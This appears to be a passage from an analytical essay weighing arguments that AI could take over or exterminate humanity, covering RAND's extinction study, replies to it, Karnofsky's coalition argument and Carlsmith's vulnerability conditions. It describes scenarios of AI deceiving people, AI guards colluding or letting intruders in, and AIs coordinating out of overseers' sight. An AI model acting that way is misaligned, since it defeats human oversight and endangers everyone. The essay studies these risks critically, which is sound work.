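Extinction is harder still to cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overwhelm people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster does not automatically do all this. They also describe an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilization.

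Extinction would end human control, so an AI that could cause extinction could also disempower humanity. But an AI might be able to disempower humanity without being able to exterminate it. The case that AI could disempower humanity is therefore always at least as strong as the case that it could exterminate humanity.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer explained the project in a Scientific American opinion article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined only whether an AI attack on humanity could succeed, not whether AI would attempt one, and they counted an attack as successful only if it killed everyone.

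Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all, whatever tools it had. The hypothesis is clearly testable, since one good counterexample would refute it. But the word "conclusively" makes it hard to refute, because a merely plausible scenario isn't enough. And failing to find a counterexample in a few cases would not show that none exists.

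The team examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

The report considers several ways in which AI might bring about nuclear war, such as a government giving it a role in launch decisions or the AI deceiving the people who make them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, says the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. In Scientific American, Vermeer explains that this would be true even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

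ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but he cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. A war that killed 5 billion people would be the worst disaster in human history, but RAND's negative finding would still stand because it concerns only extinction.

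The team was less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to kill all but roughly one person in two million. Vermeer's team thought engineered diseases might be deadly enough, but AI would still need some way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Expert opinion on engineered pathogens in general, with or without AI, is just as unsettled. Estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 over the coming century.

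In the climate case, the team concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever was still habitable, even the poles, but that deliberately heating the planet by industrial means might. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as The Sociable quotes it, but adds that it is unclear how AI would play a key role. So the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis is good evidence that someone could make the Earth uninhabitable, but much weaker evidence that AI would make this more likely.

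The report also acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Judging each threat separately may therefore understate the danger. Vermeer thinks killing everyone would be very hard for AI but not impossible. The study gives no probability, and Vermeer says the team doubted that such forecasts were useful for making policy.

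### An aim among the abilities

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice in time
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the project would fail if the AI lacked any of these "capabilities". The last three items are abilities, but the objective is a motive. The study's list of requirements therefore includes a motive, even though the study was meant to examine only ability.

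The report concludes that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three cases unless someone deliberately sought it. Each scenario requires many difficult steps, and the attacker would have to keep going after society had collapsed, when the survivors were scattered and no longer much of a threat. This conclusion goes further than assuming an attempt, which any study of whether an attempt could succeed has to do.

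This makes it harder to set motive aside. Many goals could give an AI a reason to gain power over people, but far fewer would give it a reason to hunt down the last survivors. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems are trying to defeat humanity, which is a fairly broad assumption. Supposing that they are trying to exterminate humanity means assuming a much more specific and unusual aim.

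Extinction also differs from other kinds of defeat because the AI would have to run without human maintainers. The report argues that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that enslaved people would still have workers to maintain that infrastructure.

Vermeer rejects a shutdown of AI development but recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. All would be useful even if AI never attacked anyone.

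### Control first, extinction later

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. Those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI could similarly frighten, deceive or pay people until they stopped resisting. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending this argument adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years.

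Another commenter objected that this "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That's largely right, because RAND asked whether AI could exterminate people who still run the world, and the reply assumes that AI has already taken over. The reply therefore needs a separate argument that AI could take control, and Rotterdam offers little support for that. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch knew who their attackers were and could negotiate terms. The occupation also ended within five years, because other countries kept fighting. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside countries left to fight, but it would first have to defeat them all.

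The reply is more successful against the broad conclusion that extinction would be very hard for AI. RAND's hypothesis was about every scenario anyone could describe, but its three cases do not include a takeover followed by extinction. If AI could take control, most of the obstacles RAND found would shrink, because the AI would no longer need to hide and could take as long as it liked to build machines that did the work of human maintainers. The reply shows that RAND's three cases are not enough to settle whether AI could exterminate humanity, though it does not show that AI could.

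The Observatory also criticises RAND for trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than its researchers. This applies to only some of the study's reasoning, because the number of warheads and the area of the world's farmland don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue more generally that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Such limits can rule out a particular method, but they can't show that nobody will find another.

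The point about having no hurry can be made more precise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats extinction after an AI takeover as a risk that can change over time. If *m(t)* is the rate at which humanity risks extinction at time *t*, then the chance that it is still alive at that time is

*M(t)* = e^(−∫₀ᵗ *m(s)* d*s*)

If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average and would certainly die out eventually. If the risk instead started ten times higher, at 1% a year, but halved every 50 years, it would add up to only about 0.72 over all future time, and humanity would have a 49% chance (e^−0.72) of never being wiped out. Billions of years are therefore not enough to make extinction likely. The outcome depends on whether the risk fades, which in a world controlled by AI would depend largely on what the AI wanted.

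Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. It then estimates a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years and puts expected deaths at about half of the people now alive, though it warns that these numbers are speculative and took little effort to produce. About 15 percentage points of the extinction risk come from industrial expansion that would make the planet unlivable as a side effect, about 5 from the takeover itself, and about 4 from AIs that actively want people dead.

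In the other 75% of cases, humanity survives even though the AIs could exterminate it. Redwood Research's main reason is that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. One commenter on the article thought such a preference much less likely, at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more probable. None of these numbers is reliable, but the disagreement is a useful test of the Observatory's reply. Both sides assume the AIs could kill everyone, but their estimates differ widely because they disagree about what the AIs would care about.

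The estimates also qualify RAND's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate. That claim is reasonable while people can still notice a disaster and try to stop it. If nobody could stop the AIs from covering the planet with factories, people could die out even if the AIs didn't intend to kill them.

### If AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Even disempowerment does not follow automatically from AI becoming powerful. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussion of takeover focuses on showing that AI systems might seize vast power and neglects whether humans would then lose theirs. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire great power and will not care about human flourishing, and asks what would follow.

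One simple argument is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, so if AI gains power, humans will probably lose some. Bales finds that this confuses two meanings of "power". "Power over" someone is the ability to make them do things they wouldn't otherwise do, while "power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. When one person wrongly gains power over another, the other person does lose power. But when a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, the researcher may become rich and therefore able to do more, and patients can do more too. People usually expect AI to seek power because power is useful for most goals. That reasoning is about "power to", so it doesn't directly follow that humans would be worse off.

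Bales looks for better arguments by separating three ways in which people could be disempowered:

- **Domination:** AI has illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over the shape of civilization.

In the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account, which Bales draws on, one party dominates another if it can control it, even if it never does. A kind master, for example, still dominates his slave. If AI systems were far more capable than people, ran crucial military and economic systems, and could ignore human interests, Bales thinks they would plausibly dominate humanity in this sense even if they never gave an order. This is the outcome that an ability-first argument comes closest to establishing without any claim about what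 AI will do. Some people will doubt that unused power amounts to disempowerment. Bales regards the point as relatively clear and spends the rest of his paper on domination that AI systems actually exercise.

AI systems might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This argument only works if the AIs are strong enough to control people but not so strong that they have nothing to gain from human work and nothing to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves gradually, it may well pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, if any AI that could control humanity would be too advanced to have a reason to. In that case, greater ability would weaken this particular argument that AI would disempower humanity.

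The AIs would also have to find force more effective than trade. War damages even the winner, and people would fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Paying people to work might take fewer resources than forcing them to. Bales accepts that AIs could also use economic pressure to control people, as powerful countries sometimes do, but a defender of the argument would then have to explain how ordinary trade leads to disempowerment.

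His other argument does not need a Goldilocks zone. An AI that never gives a human an order could still take the land, energy and materials that people need. Whether it would take that much depends on the scope of its goals. An AI whose goal is to advise on a single share trade within the next minute needs very little. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more and, if it had enough power, might leave people without the means to live well. Bales thinks it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. He also notes that very many AIs with modest goals could have a similar effect, like a plague of locusts, which fits Karnofsky's concern with numbers better than the case of a single AI with unlimited goals.

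Disenfranchisement need not be terrible for the people it affects. Bales imagines AI systems building a civilization across the galaxy while humans keep most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there. People would have no say in most of what happened in the universe. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment, which is partly a question about values.

Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Three are about ability: AI systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will be more numerous, and people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The other seven are about the AIs' goals or the circumstances in which they pursue them. The case doesn't need all ten to be true, but proving everything Karnofsky says about ability would still address less than half of them. Bales concludes that the case is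 relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about extremely capable AI with far-reaching goals, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### The outcomes compared

| Outcome | What AI would need | How strong the case is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | To escape oversight, or for people to give it up | The strongest of the five, though current systems are not capable enough |
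| Domination without any use of force | The ability to control people and ignore their interests | Strong if the ability claim is true, but some doubt that unused power is disempowerment |
| Permanent disempowerment | To take power and keep it, with goals that give it a reason to | Fairly strong if AI is extremely capable and has far-reaching goals; otherwise much weaker |
| Extinction by direct attack | All four of RAND's requirements, including the aim of killing everyone | Weak: no plausible nuclear route, and no conclusive case for the others |
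| Extinction after a takeover | Lasting control, and too little concern for people to keep them alive | Strong on ability once control is granted, but uncertain on motive |

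## What the ability claim already assumes about motives

RAND's researchers meant to study only ability, yet their list of requirements includes an objective. Karnofsky also makes an assumption about motives when he asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. That supposition describes what a great many systems want as well as what they can do.

The assumption about motives also covers the AIs that humans use for defence. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs could find safety from a shutdown, and adds that they would be especially likely to win if the AIs working together included "most of the ones humans were trying to use for help". Suppose a company uses one AI to guard its network against another. If the guard's aim changes and it lets the intruder in, the company loses its defence even though the guard is as skilled as before.

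The ability to defeat humanity would depend more on what other AI systems want in a world full of them than in a world with few, because they would do much of the work on both sides. A politician's ability to win an election similarly depends on how other people choose to vote.

Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming AIs coordinate, which is reasonable for a conditional claim. But anyone who later estimates the chance of defeat needs to account for the chance that most AIs turn on humanity together, which is lower than the chance that some AI does.

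Karnofsky also says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. A forum post, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, objects that many of his steps, such as bribing people, deploying military robots and protecting servers, seem to need a central body that maintains an accurate picture of the world and makes joint plans from it. It asks what AIs would need to maintain a picture as good as the US military's, and what alarms they would set off in the process. Karnofsky could answer that revolutions often begin without a central command. But in his scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves for a long time while their numbers grow, and hold back until they can win. Even if he allows for a few scattered incidents, that requires a huge population to keep a secret.

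### Ten equal populations

The outcome of a conflict depends heavily on which AIs join the attack. Suppose ten developers each run an AI population of equal size and skill. Each population has a strength of 1, and human forces without AI help have a combined strength of 1. Some of the populations turn on humans, and the rest keep defending them.

| Populations that attack | Attackers' strength | Defenders' strength | Ratio |
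|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Five | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Ten | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The ratio rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, even though no system gains new abilities. Each population that changes sides raises the ratio both by strengthening the attack and by weakening the defence.

How many populations it takes to win depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. If *k* populations attack and they need *r* times the defenders' strength, they win when

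*k* > *r*(11 − *k*)

With *r* at 1, six populations are enough. If attackers need a threefold advantage, they need nine populations. If they can win with a third of the defenders' strength, three are enough, and if *r* is below 0.1, one can win alone. An engineered pathogen might let one population win alone, since releasing a disease may be far easier than protecting everyone from it.

The defence, like the attack, depends on an assumption about motives, because the remaining populations have to be willing to fight. If five attack and the other five stop work, the attackers face only the humans and outmatch them five to one.

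Real populations would not be equal, and their strengths would not simply add up. The example still shows that the ability to defeat humanity belongs to a coalition, and that measuring it requires specifying who is in the coalition and who opposes it.

This affects what "AI could defeat humanity" means. If one population could beat humans and the nine others, then all ten together could certainly beat humans alone, but the reverse does not hold. The claim about AI as a whole is therefore weaker than the claim about any single system, so it is easier to defend but less follows from it. For example, the world's soldiers together could probably overthrow every government that pays them, but this is not very alarming because they serve rival governments and most of them don't want to.

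Karnofsky's argument assumes less about AI ability than Bostrom's, but more about motives. Bostrom describes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, which could defeat humanity alone, so his argument needs only one AI with the wrong goals. Karnofsky's argument works even if AIs have only ordinary professional skill, but it needs a great many of them to be on the same side.

### The balance of power

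Karnofsky argues that having AI spread across many companies and governments won't protect civilization if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, because what matters then is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He does consider it a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI that the resulting balance of power would stop anyone from bringing down civilization.

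Given his stipulation, he is right, because in the last row of the table it makes no difference that ten separate companies own the ten populations. But people who raise the objection usually mean that the situation in that row is unlikely, and his reply assumes that it occurs.

Several readers questioned this point when the essay appeared on discussion forums. One argued that corporations would run most AIs, would want them to follow corporate orders, and would use other AIs to check that they did. The reader concluded that a general uprising of the "AI workers of the world" would be improbable, but still worried that companies and states full of obedient AI might pursue ends that were bad for people in general.

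Karnofsky answered that nobody should take such effective control of AI for granted, and that the question was outside the scope of his essay. The reader replied that AIs planning a revolt must be able to trust each other, and that every method of building trust they had seen would also help the people watching the AIs. For example, if AIs can plot by email, a person can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. On this view, creating trust between AIs and aligning them are linked problems, so it is unrealistic to imagine a world where trust is easy to create but alignment is hopeless.

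That is a good argument about AIs of roughly human ability, which might be no better than people at spotting an impostor. It also suggests that any very large conspiracy is vulnerable, because a single loyal member could report it. The argument is much weaker if AIs can verify each other's intentions in ways that people can't follow.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could do that. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and expects the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humans out, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks that competition provides. Yudkowsky offers a reason why AIs with different goals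 might form a coalition, which Karnofsky's essay does not. But his reason depends on AIs being able to read each other's code and on their owners letting them, and rival companies have a strong incentive to keep their systems closed to outsiders.

### Why the AIs would share a goal

Another reader asked Karnofsky why AIs should be expected to cooperate. The reader suggested that if they were extreme optimizers, even a tiny difference in their goals might break up an alliance, and their rivalry might give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer. He thought that if developers produced all the AIs by very similar methods, there was at least a reasonably high chance that they would share many goals, and a similar chance that they would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

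Similar origins make similar goals more likely, but similar goals can still conflict. People go to war with neighbours who have much the same brains and upbringing. Two copies of a selfish AI would have opposed interests even though their characters were identical, because each would want the power for itself.

Someone else in the discussion appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that nearly all goals require resources and that humans hold those resources. Another participant pointed out that this argument is about a single agent. It explains why an AI might want power but not why it would share power with other AIs, and two parties that want the same land have a reason to fight over it.

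A better answer is that AIs with conflicting goals might still cooperate if each expected to gain, as people sometimes do. Karnofsky agreed, and said he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main argument against catastrophe were that AIs would fail to cooperate even though they all wanted to defeat humanity. But his reply assumes that all the AIs want to defeat humanity, so it doesn't address a world in which half of them are content to keep working for their owners.

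Defenders of the essay also pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where the conquerors fought one another while taking over the continent. The example shows that a divided side can still win. But the conquerors also had local allies, who joined them for their own reasons and often regretted it. In a conflict involving AI, some people might likewise help the AIs, and some AIs might help the people. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other.

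Karnofsky later treated the matter as open. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he lists "AI checks and balances" as one reason for optimism, meaning that people would use some AIs to criticize, supervise and even rewrite others. He compares this to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and gets the candidates to evaluate each other. He hopes that human interests could win out even if no single AI was safe on its own, which is possible only if the AIs do not all coordinate against humans.

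### Carlsmith's global vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith has since described AI's strength in terms of whose choices keep humanity in power. In a 2025 essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines a "global vulnerability condition" as a situation in which humanity keeps its power only through some combination of people restricting what their AIs can do and AIs choosing not to seek power despite having a substantial chance of getting it.

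Carlsmith calls a vulnerability local, rather than global, when people could still recover from it. For example, an AI might be able to interfere with its own training to keep its values as they are, without being able to escape or take over anything. He also separates vulnerability in general from vulnerability to motivations. A laboratory is vulnerable in the general sense if it relies on security measures to hold its AI, and vulnerable to the AI's motivations if it knows the AI could break out and counts on its not wanting to.

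He then divides the cases by how many AIs would have to act and whether they would have to act together. In his 2024 essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, he gives a fuller version of this scheme and judges how avoidable each situation is. The table combines that essay's four types with his later terms.

| What AI could do | Which AIs would have to turn | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
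|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | Only that one | Good enough to be worth working towards |
| A group could take over by cooperating | All the members, in coordination | Harder |
| A group could disempower people within a short period, without cooperating | All the members, at about the same time | Harder still |
| A group could disempower people over a long period, without cooperating | All the members, but further apart | Easier than over a short period |

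The least familiar cases are those in which the AIs don't cooperate with each other. Suppose one company's best model goes rogue, and people turn to a second company's model for help. If the second model then goes rogue for its own reasons, people are in serious trouble, even though the two AIs haven't helped each other and might even be fighting.

How the scheme applies to Karnofsky depends on what counts as one AI. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith suggests counting each running copy of a model separately, which makes Karnofsky's several hundred million copies a very large group. Carlsmith had previously counted copies as a single agent if they shared impartial goals. Neither rule works perfectly, and he says if one copy escaped, multiplied and took over, he would still be inclined to call that a takeover by a single AI.

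### Why the first case looks avoidable and the others don't

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over the world. They could do this by spreading power among many parties and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent time strengthening computer security and testing the systems that monitor their successors, and rival developers would be close behind. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast.

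However, this defence consists largely of other AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent security system, and defeating an army that uses AI may require another army that uses AI. If people can restrain agent A only by having agents B, C and D watch it, A can no longer take over alone, but all four together might be able to.

In the earlier example, if there are *n* equally strong AI populations and humans are as strong as one of them, a lone attacker has 1/*n* the strength of the defenders, and all the AIs together have *n* times the strength of the humans. Going from ten populations to twenty therefore halves a lone attacker's relative strength and doubles the advantage the AIs would have if they all turned against humans. A balance of power does protect people against a single rogue AI, as the objectors say, but it does so by making people depend more on the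 other AIs.

The guards might still be unable to join the prisoner, because they might have no way of communicating that people couldn't monitor. Carlsmith thinks research on preventing coordination is neglected. People could also rely less on AI agents of the dangerous kind. For example, an AI that cares only about its immediate task might be able to look for hidden weaknesses in code, since that doesn't require long-term goals. Tools whose workings people can check and technologies that favour defenders would also help. Carlsmith expects these measures to work better on systems somewhat above human level than on highly superintelligent ones.

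Cutting off communication would also not stop AIs from acting separately. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many AIs at once. One visible revolt could also set off others, because the remaining AIs might want a share of the gains or fear that its failure would leave them in a worse position. If two AIs go rogue six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, which would hardly be possible if they were only a few days apart.

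Carlsmith thinks that the default path to superintelligent agents leads to a global vulnerability of some kind. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the dependence on AI guards is a solid reason for it. He is also clear that more has to go wrong to produce the situations that are harder to avoid. Anyone predicting a coordinated takeover has to explain why all the necessary AIs are misaligned, how they cooperate, why they would benefit when each gets only a share, and why they would prefer this alliance to one that leaves people with real power. Similarly, a large enough crowd could take everything a man called Bob owns. Morality and the law help prevent this, but so do the trouble of organizing a crowd, the small size of each share, and the lack of any reason to pick on Bob.

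### How alike the systems are

How many AIs would turn against humanity depends on how correlated their motives are. *The polarity problem draft*, a philosophical paper, compares a world with one superintelligence to a world with many, where each has a 10% chance of being aligned. In the first, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In the second, about a tenth of the superintelligences will be on humanity's side, which the paper argues is probably better because people may survive if a "critical mass" is aligned.

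Whether it is better depends on how large the critical mass must be. Suppose there are ten systems, each with that 10% chance of being aligned, and every misaligned system joins the attack.

| Aligned systems needed for humanity to survive | Chance, if the systems vary independently | Chance, if all ten turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
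| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

In the top row, the AIs could win only if all ten acted together, so one loyal system is enough to save humanity. In the bottom row, each AI could take over alone, so one misaligned system is enough to defeat humanity. If the systems are independent, the paper's optimism is justified when one or two aligned systems are enough, but not when it takes three. The 10% is an illustration, but other low figures would give a similar pattern.

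The last column is why Carlsmith pays attention to training methods. Copies of one model will nearly always be aligned or misaligned together. Models from different companies may be too if the companies train them in similar ways, but a company that uses notably different techniques is more likely to have a loyal system when a competitor's goes rogue. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines a closely related problem by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail. If all the techniques fail in the same circumstances, using several gives no more protection than using one. The same would be true of several companies that each relied on a different technique.

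## Whether ability alone justifies alarm

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems' ability to defeat humanity, if enough of them tried, would alone be reason to worry. Few things that exist today could end civilization if they "tried". So he thinks people who are about to create one should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous, instead of why it would be.

### Few things could end civilization

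Karnofsky supports the first point with history. Civilization has lasted for thousands of years, so natural disasters capable of ending it must be rare. He also dismisses alien invasion, because there is no evidence of one in millions of years. He fears something that can make plans and develop technology as humans do, and that can outnumber them and have more resources. He sees very few candidates besides AI.

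That is a fair reason to single AI out for attention. But if few things could end civilization, there are also few cases from which to judge how often that ability leads to an attempt. The closest examples are probably the governments with large nuclear arsenals. People worry about those arsenals even when they believe no leader wants a war, so the ability to do harm can justify concern without hostile intent. But they also know a good deal about how leaders behave when frightened or mistaken. Karnofsky asks readers to worry about AI before they have any comparable knowledge of its motives.

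He still sets a condition about motive, though an undemanding one. At the end of the essay, he says AI is a big enough worry for him if there is "a real possibility" that AI systems will have different values from people and cooperate to defeat them.

The step from ability to alarm also depends on Karnofsky's forecast that powerful enough AI could arrive this century. Someone who thinks such AI is a thousand years away can accept the claim about its ability without being alarmed.

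Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has still been more capable than the last. Critics in a 2022 debate pointed out that GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human level.

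Alexander's question, why AI wouldn't keep improving, has the same form as Karnofsky's. But Alexander can point to years of improvement, while Karnofsky can't point to any record of powerful AIs turning on people.

### Skilled humans and clever aliens

The two best-known illustrations of this step both involve visitors or strangers. In Karnofsky's, a planet of skilled humans is trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Much of the alarm comes from the assumption that they are trying to do so. Without it, the planet might be a threat or a valuable trading partner.

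The blogger Dynomight avoids that problem in *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025) by asking readers to consider aliens with an IQ of 300 coming to Earth. Few people would insist that this would definitely be fine, and they should be just as reluctant to insist on it for an equally intelligent AI.

Dynomight wanted the argument with the fewest assumptions, because each extra detail gives people something else to reject. In a discussion of the post, Dynomight agreed that faster reproduction would make the scenario more worrying, but didn't want to add it, since someone might answer that AI needs too much computing power to "reproduce" quickly.

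Because the argument assumes so little, its conclusion is weak. Even a one-in-a-million danger is "not definitely fine." One reader objected that everything carries some risk, and guessed that the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years and might help with more immediate problems. Dynomight agreed that recommending a policy requires comparing risks with rewards. Dynomight thinks the risk from AI is large enough to justify significant spending, but says this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument."

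The comparison to aliens also brings in assumptions that don't follow from intelligence or numbers. The aliens' goals are unknown, they owe people nothing because they have a separate origin, and readers will tend to picture them as one group with shared loyalties. Karnofsky's comparison to humans on another planet likewise brings in ambition, fear and a dislike of taking orders.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, raises a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2015 comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock asks which of the animal's properties people are attributing to the software, and how they established that the software has them. He is mainly attacking the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings power over others, but his question applies equally to motives.

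AI differs from aliens because people make it. Developers choose what to train it on and which behaviour to reward, and they can put copies of it through thousands of tests. This gives them far more evidence about its goals than anyone could have about an alien's. If they dislike the test results, they can change the system or decide not to release it. But a system can pass its tests while aiming at something its developers didn't intend.

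In the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see the human origin of AI as a reason for concern. They agree that AI systems do not form goals at random. But they argue that companies will want AI workers that promote the company's success, and companies are often in conflict, so the training will favour some people's interests over others'. This is a good reason to expect AI to take sides in human disputes, but a much weaker reason to expect it to turn on everyone, since a company that trains an AI to beat its competitors still wants customers.

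### Four ways humanity could survive

*AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise combines a forecast with a claim about ability. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It doesn't cover a world in which AIs govern but leave people a good deal of freedom.

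Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes two ways for each to fail.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving fast, and millions of human-level AIs might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, while each developer gains by racing ahead |
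| Alignment | AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | AIs and people would compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

An AI can be aligned in this sense without being virtuous. One that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for outer space, would be safe enough. But a laboratory whose AI had left would presumably build another one it could use, so indifferent AI might not stay the norm. Oversight has a similar weakness, because researchers who have made one system safe will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

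A ban looks more likely after a frightening accident. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. The paper notes that no lesson from a past accident has shaped technology for as long as a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues openly use the survival stories to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. When writers describe how AI might destroy humanity, critics naturally reply that the description is speculative. If sceptics are asked instead how humanity will survive, they may find that their own stories are equally speculative. This approach is a more detailed version of Karnofsky's question "Why wouldn't it be?"

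The paper then turns the stories into numbers. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances that each succeeds, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, then

chance of destruction = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

The results for several imaginary forecasters are far apart:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
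|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist gives survival a 99.99% chance and the pessimist gives it 34%, so the optimist thinks survival about three times likelier. Cappelen and colleagues put this figure at 6,561, but that is how many times likelier the pessimist thinks destruction is.

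The paper considers the strong optimist's numbers inappropriate because every story faces serious difficulties, and concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". It calculates that if a plateau has at most an 80% chance, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of emerging. Anyone who wants to keep the chance of destruction under 5% must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

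### Can the burden of proof shift this way?

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that 75% is too confident. Someone who gave alignment and oversight a combined chance of 95% would get a 1% chance of destruction. The difficulties in the paper are good reasons to doubt that figure, but they don't support any particular alternative.

Giving every survival story an even chance when the evidence is thin biases the result, because the chance of destruction then depends on how many stories are counted. With one story at 50%, the chance of destruction is 50%. With four it is 6.25%, and with ten it is about 0.1%. A sceptic could lower the result by dividing the same possibilities more finely and giving each new story 50% too. To prevent this, the conditional chances in the formula would have to change with the divisions, and estimating them takes evidence about AI's motives and human safeguards.

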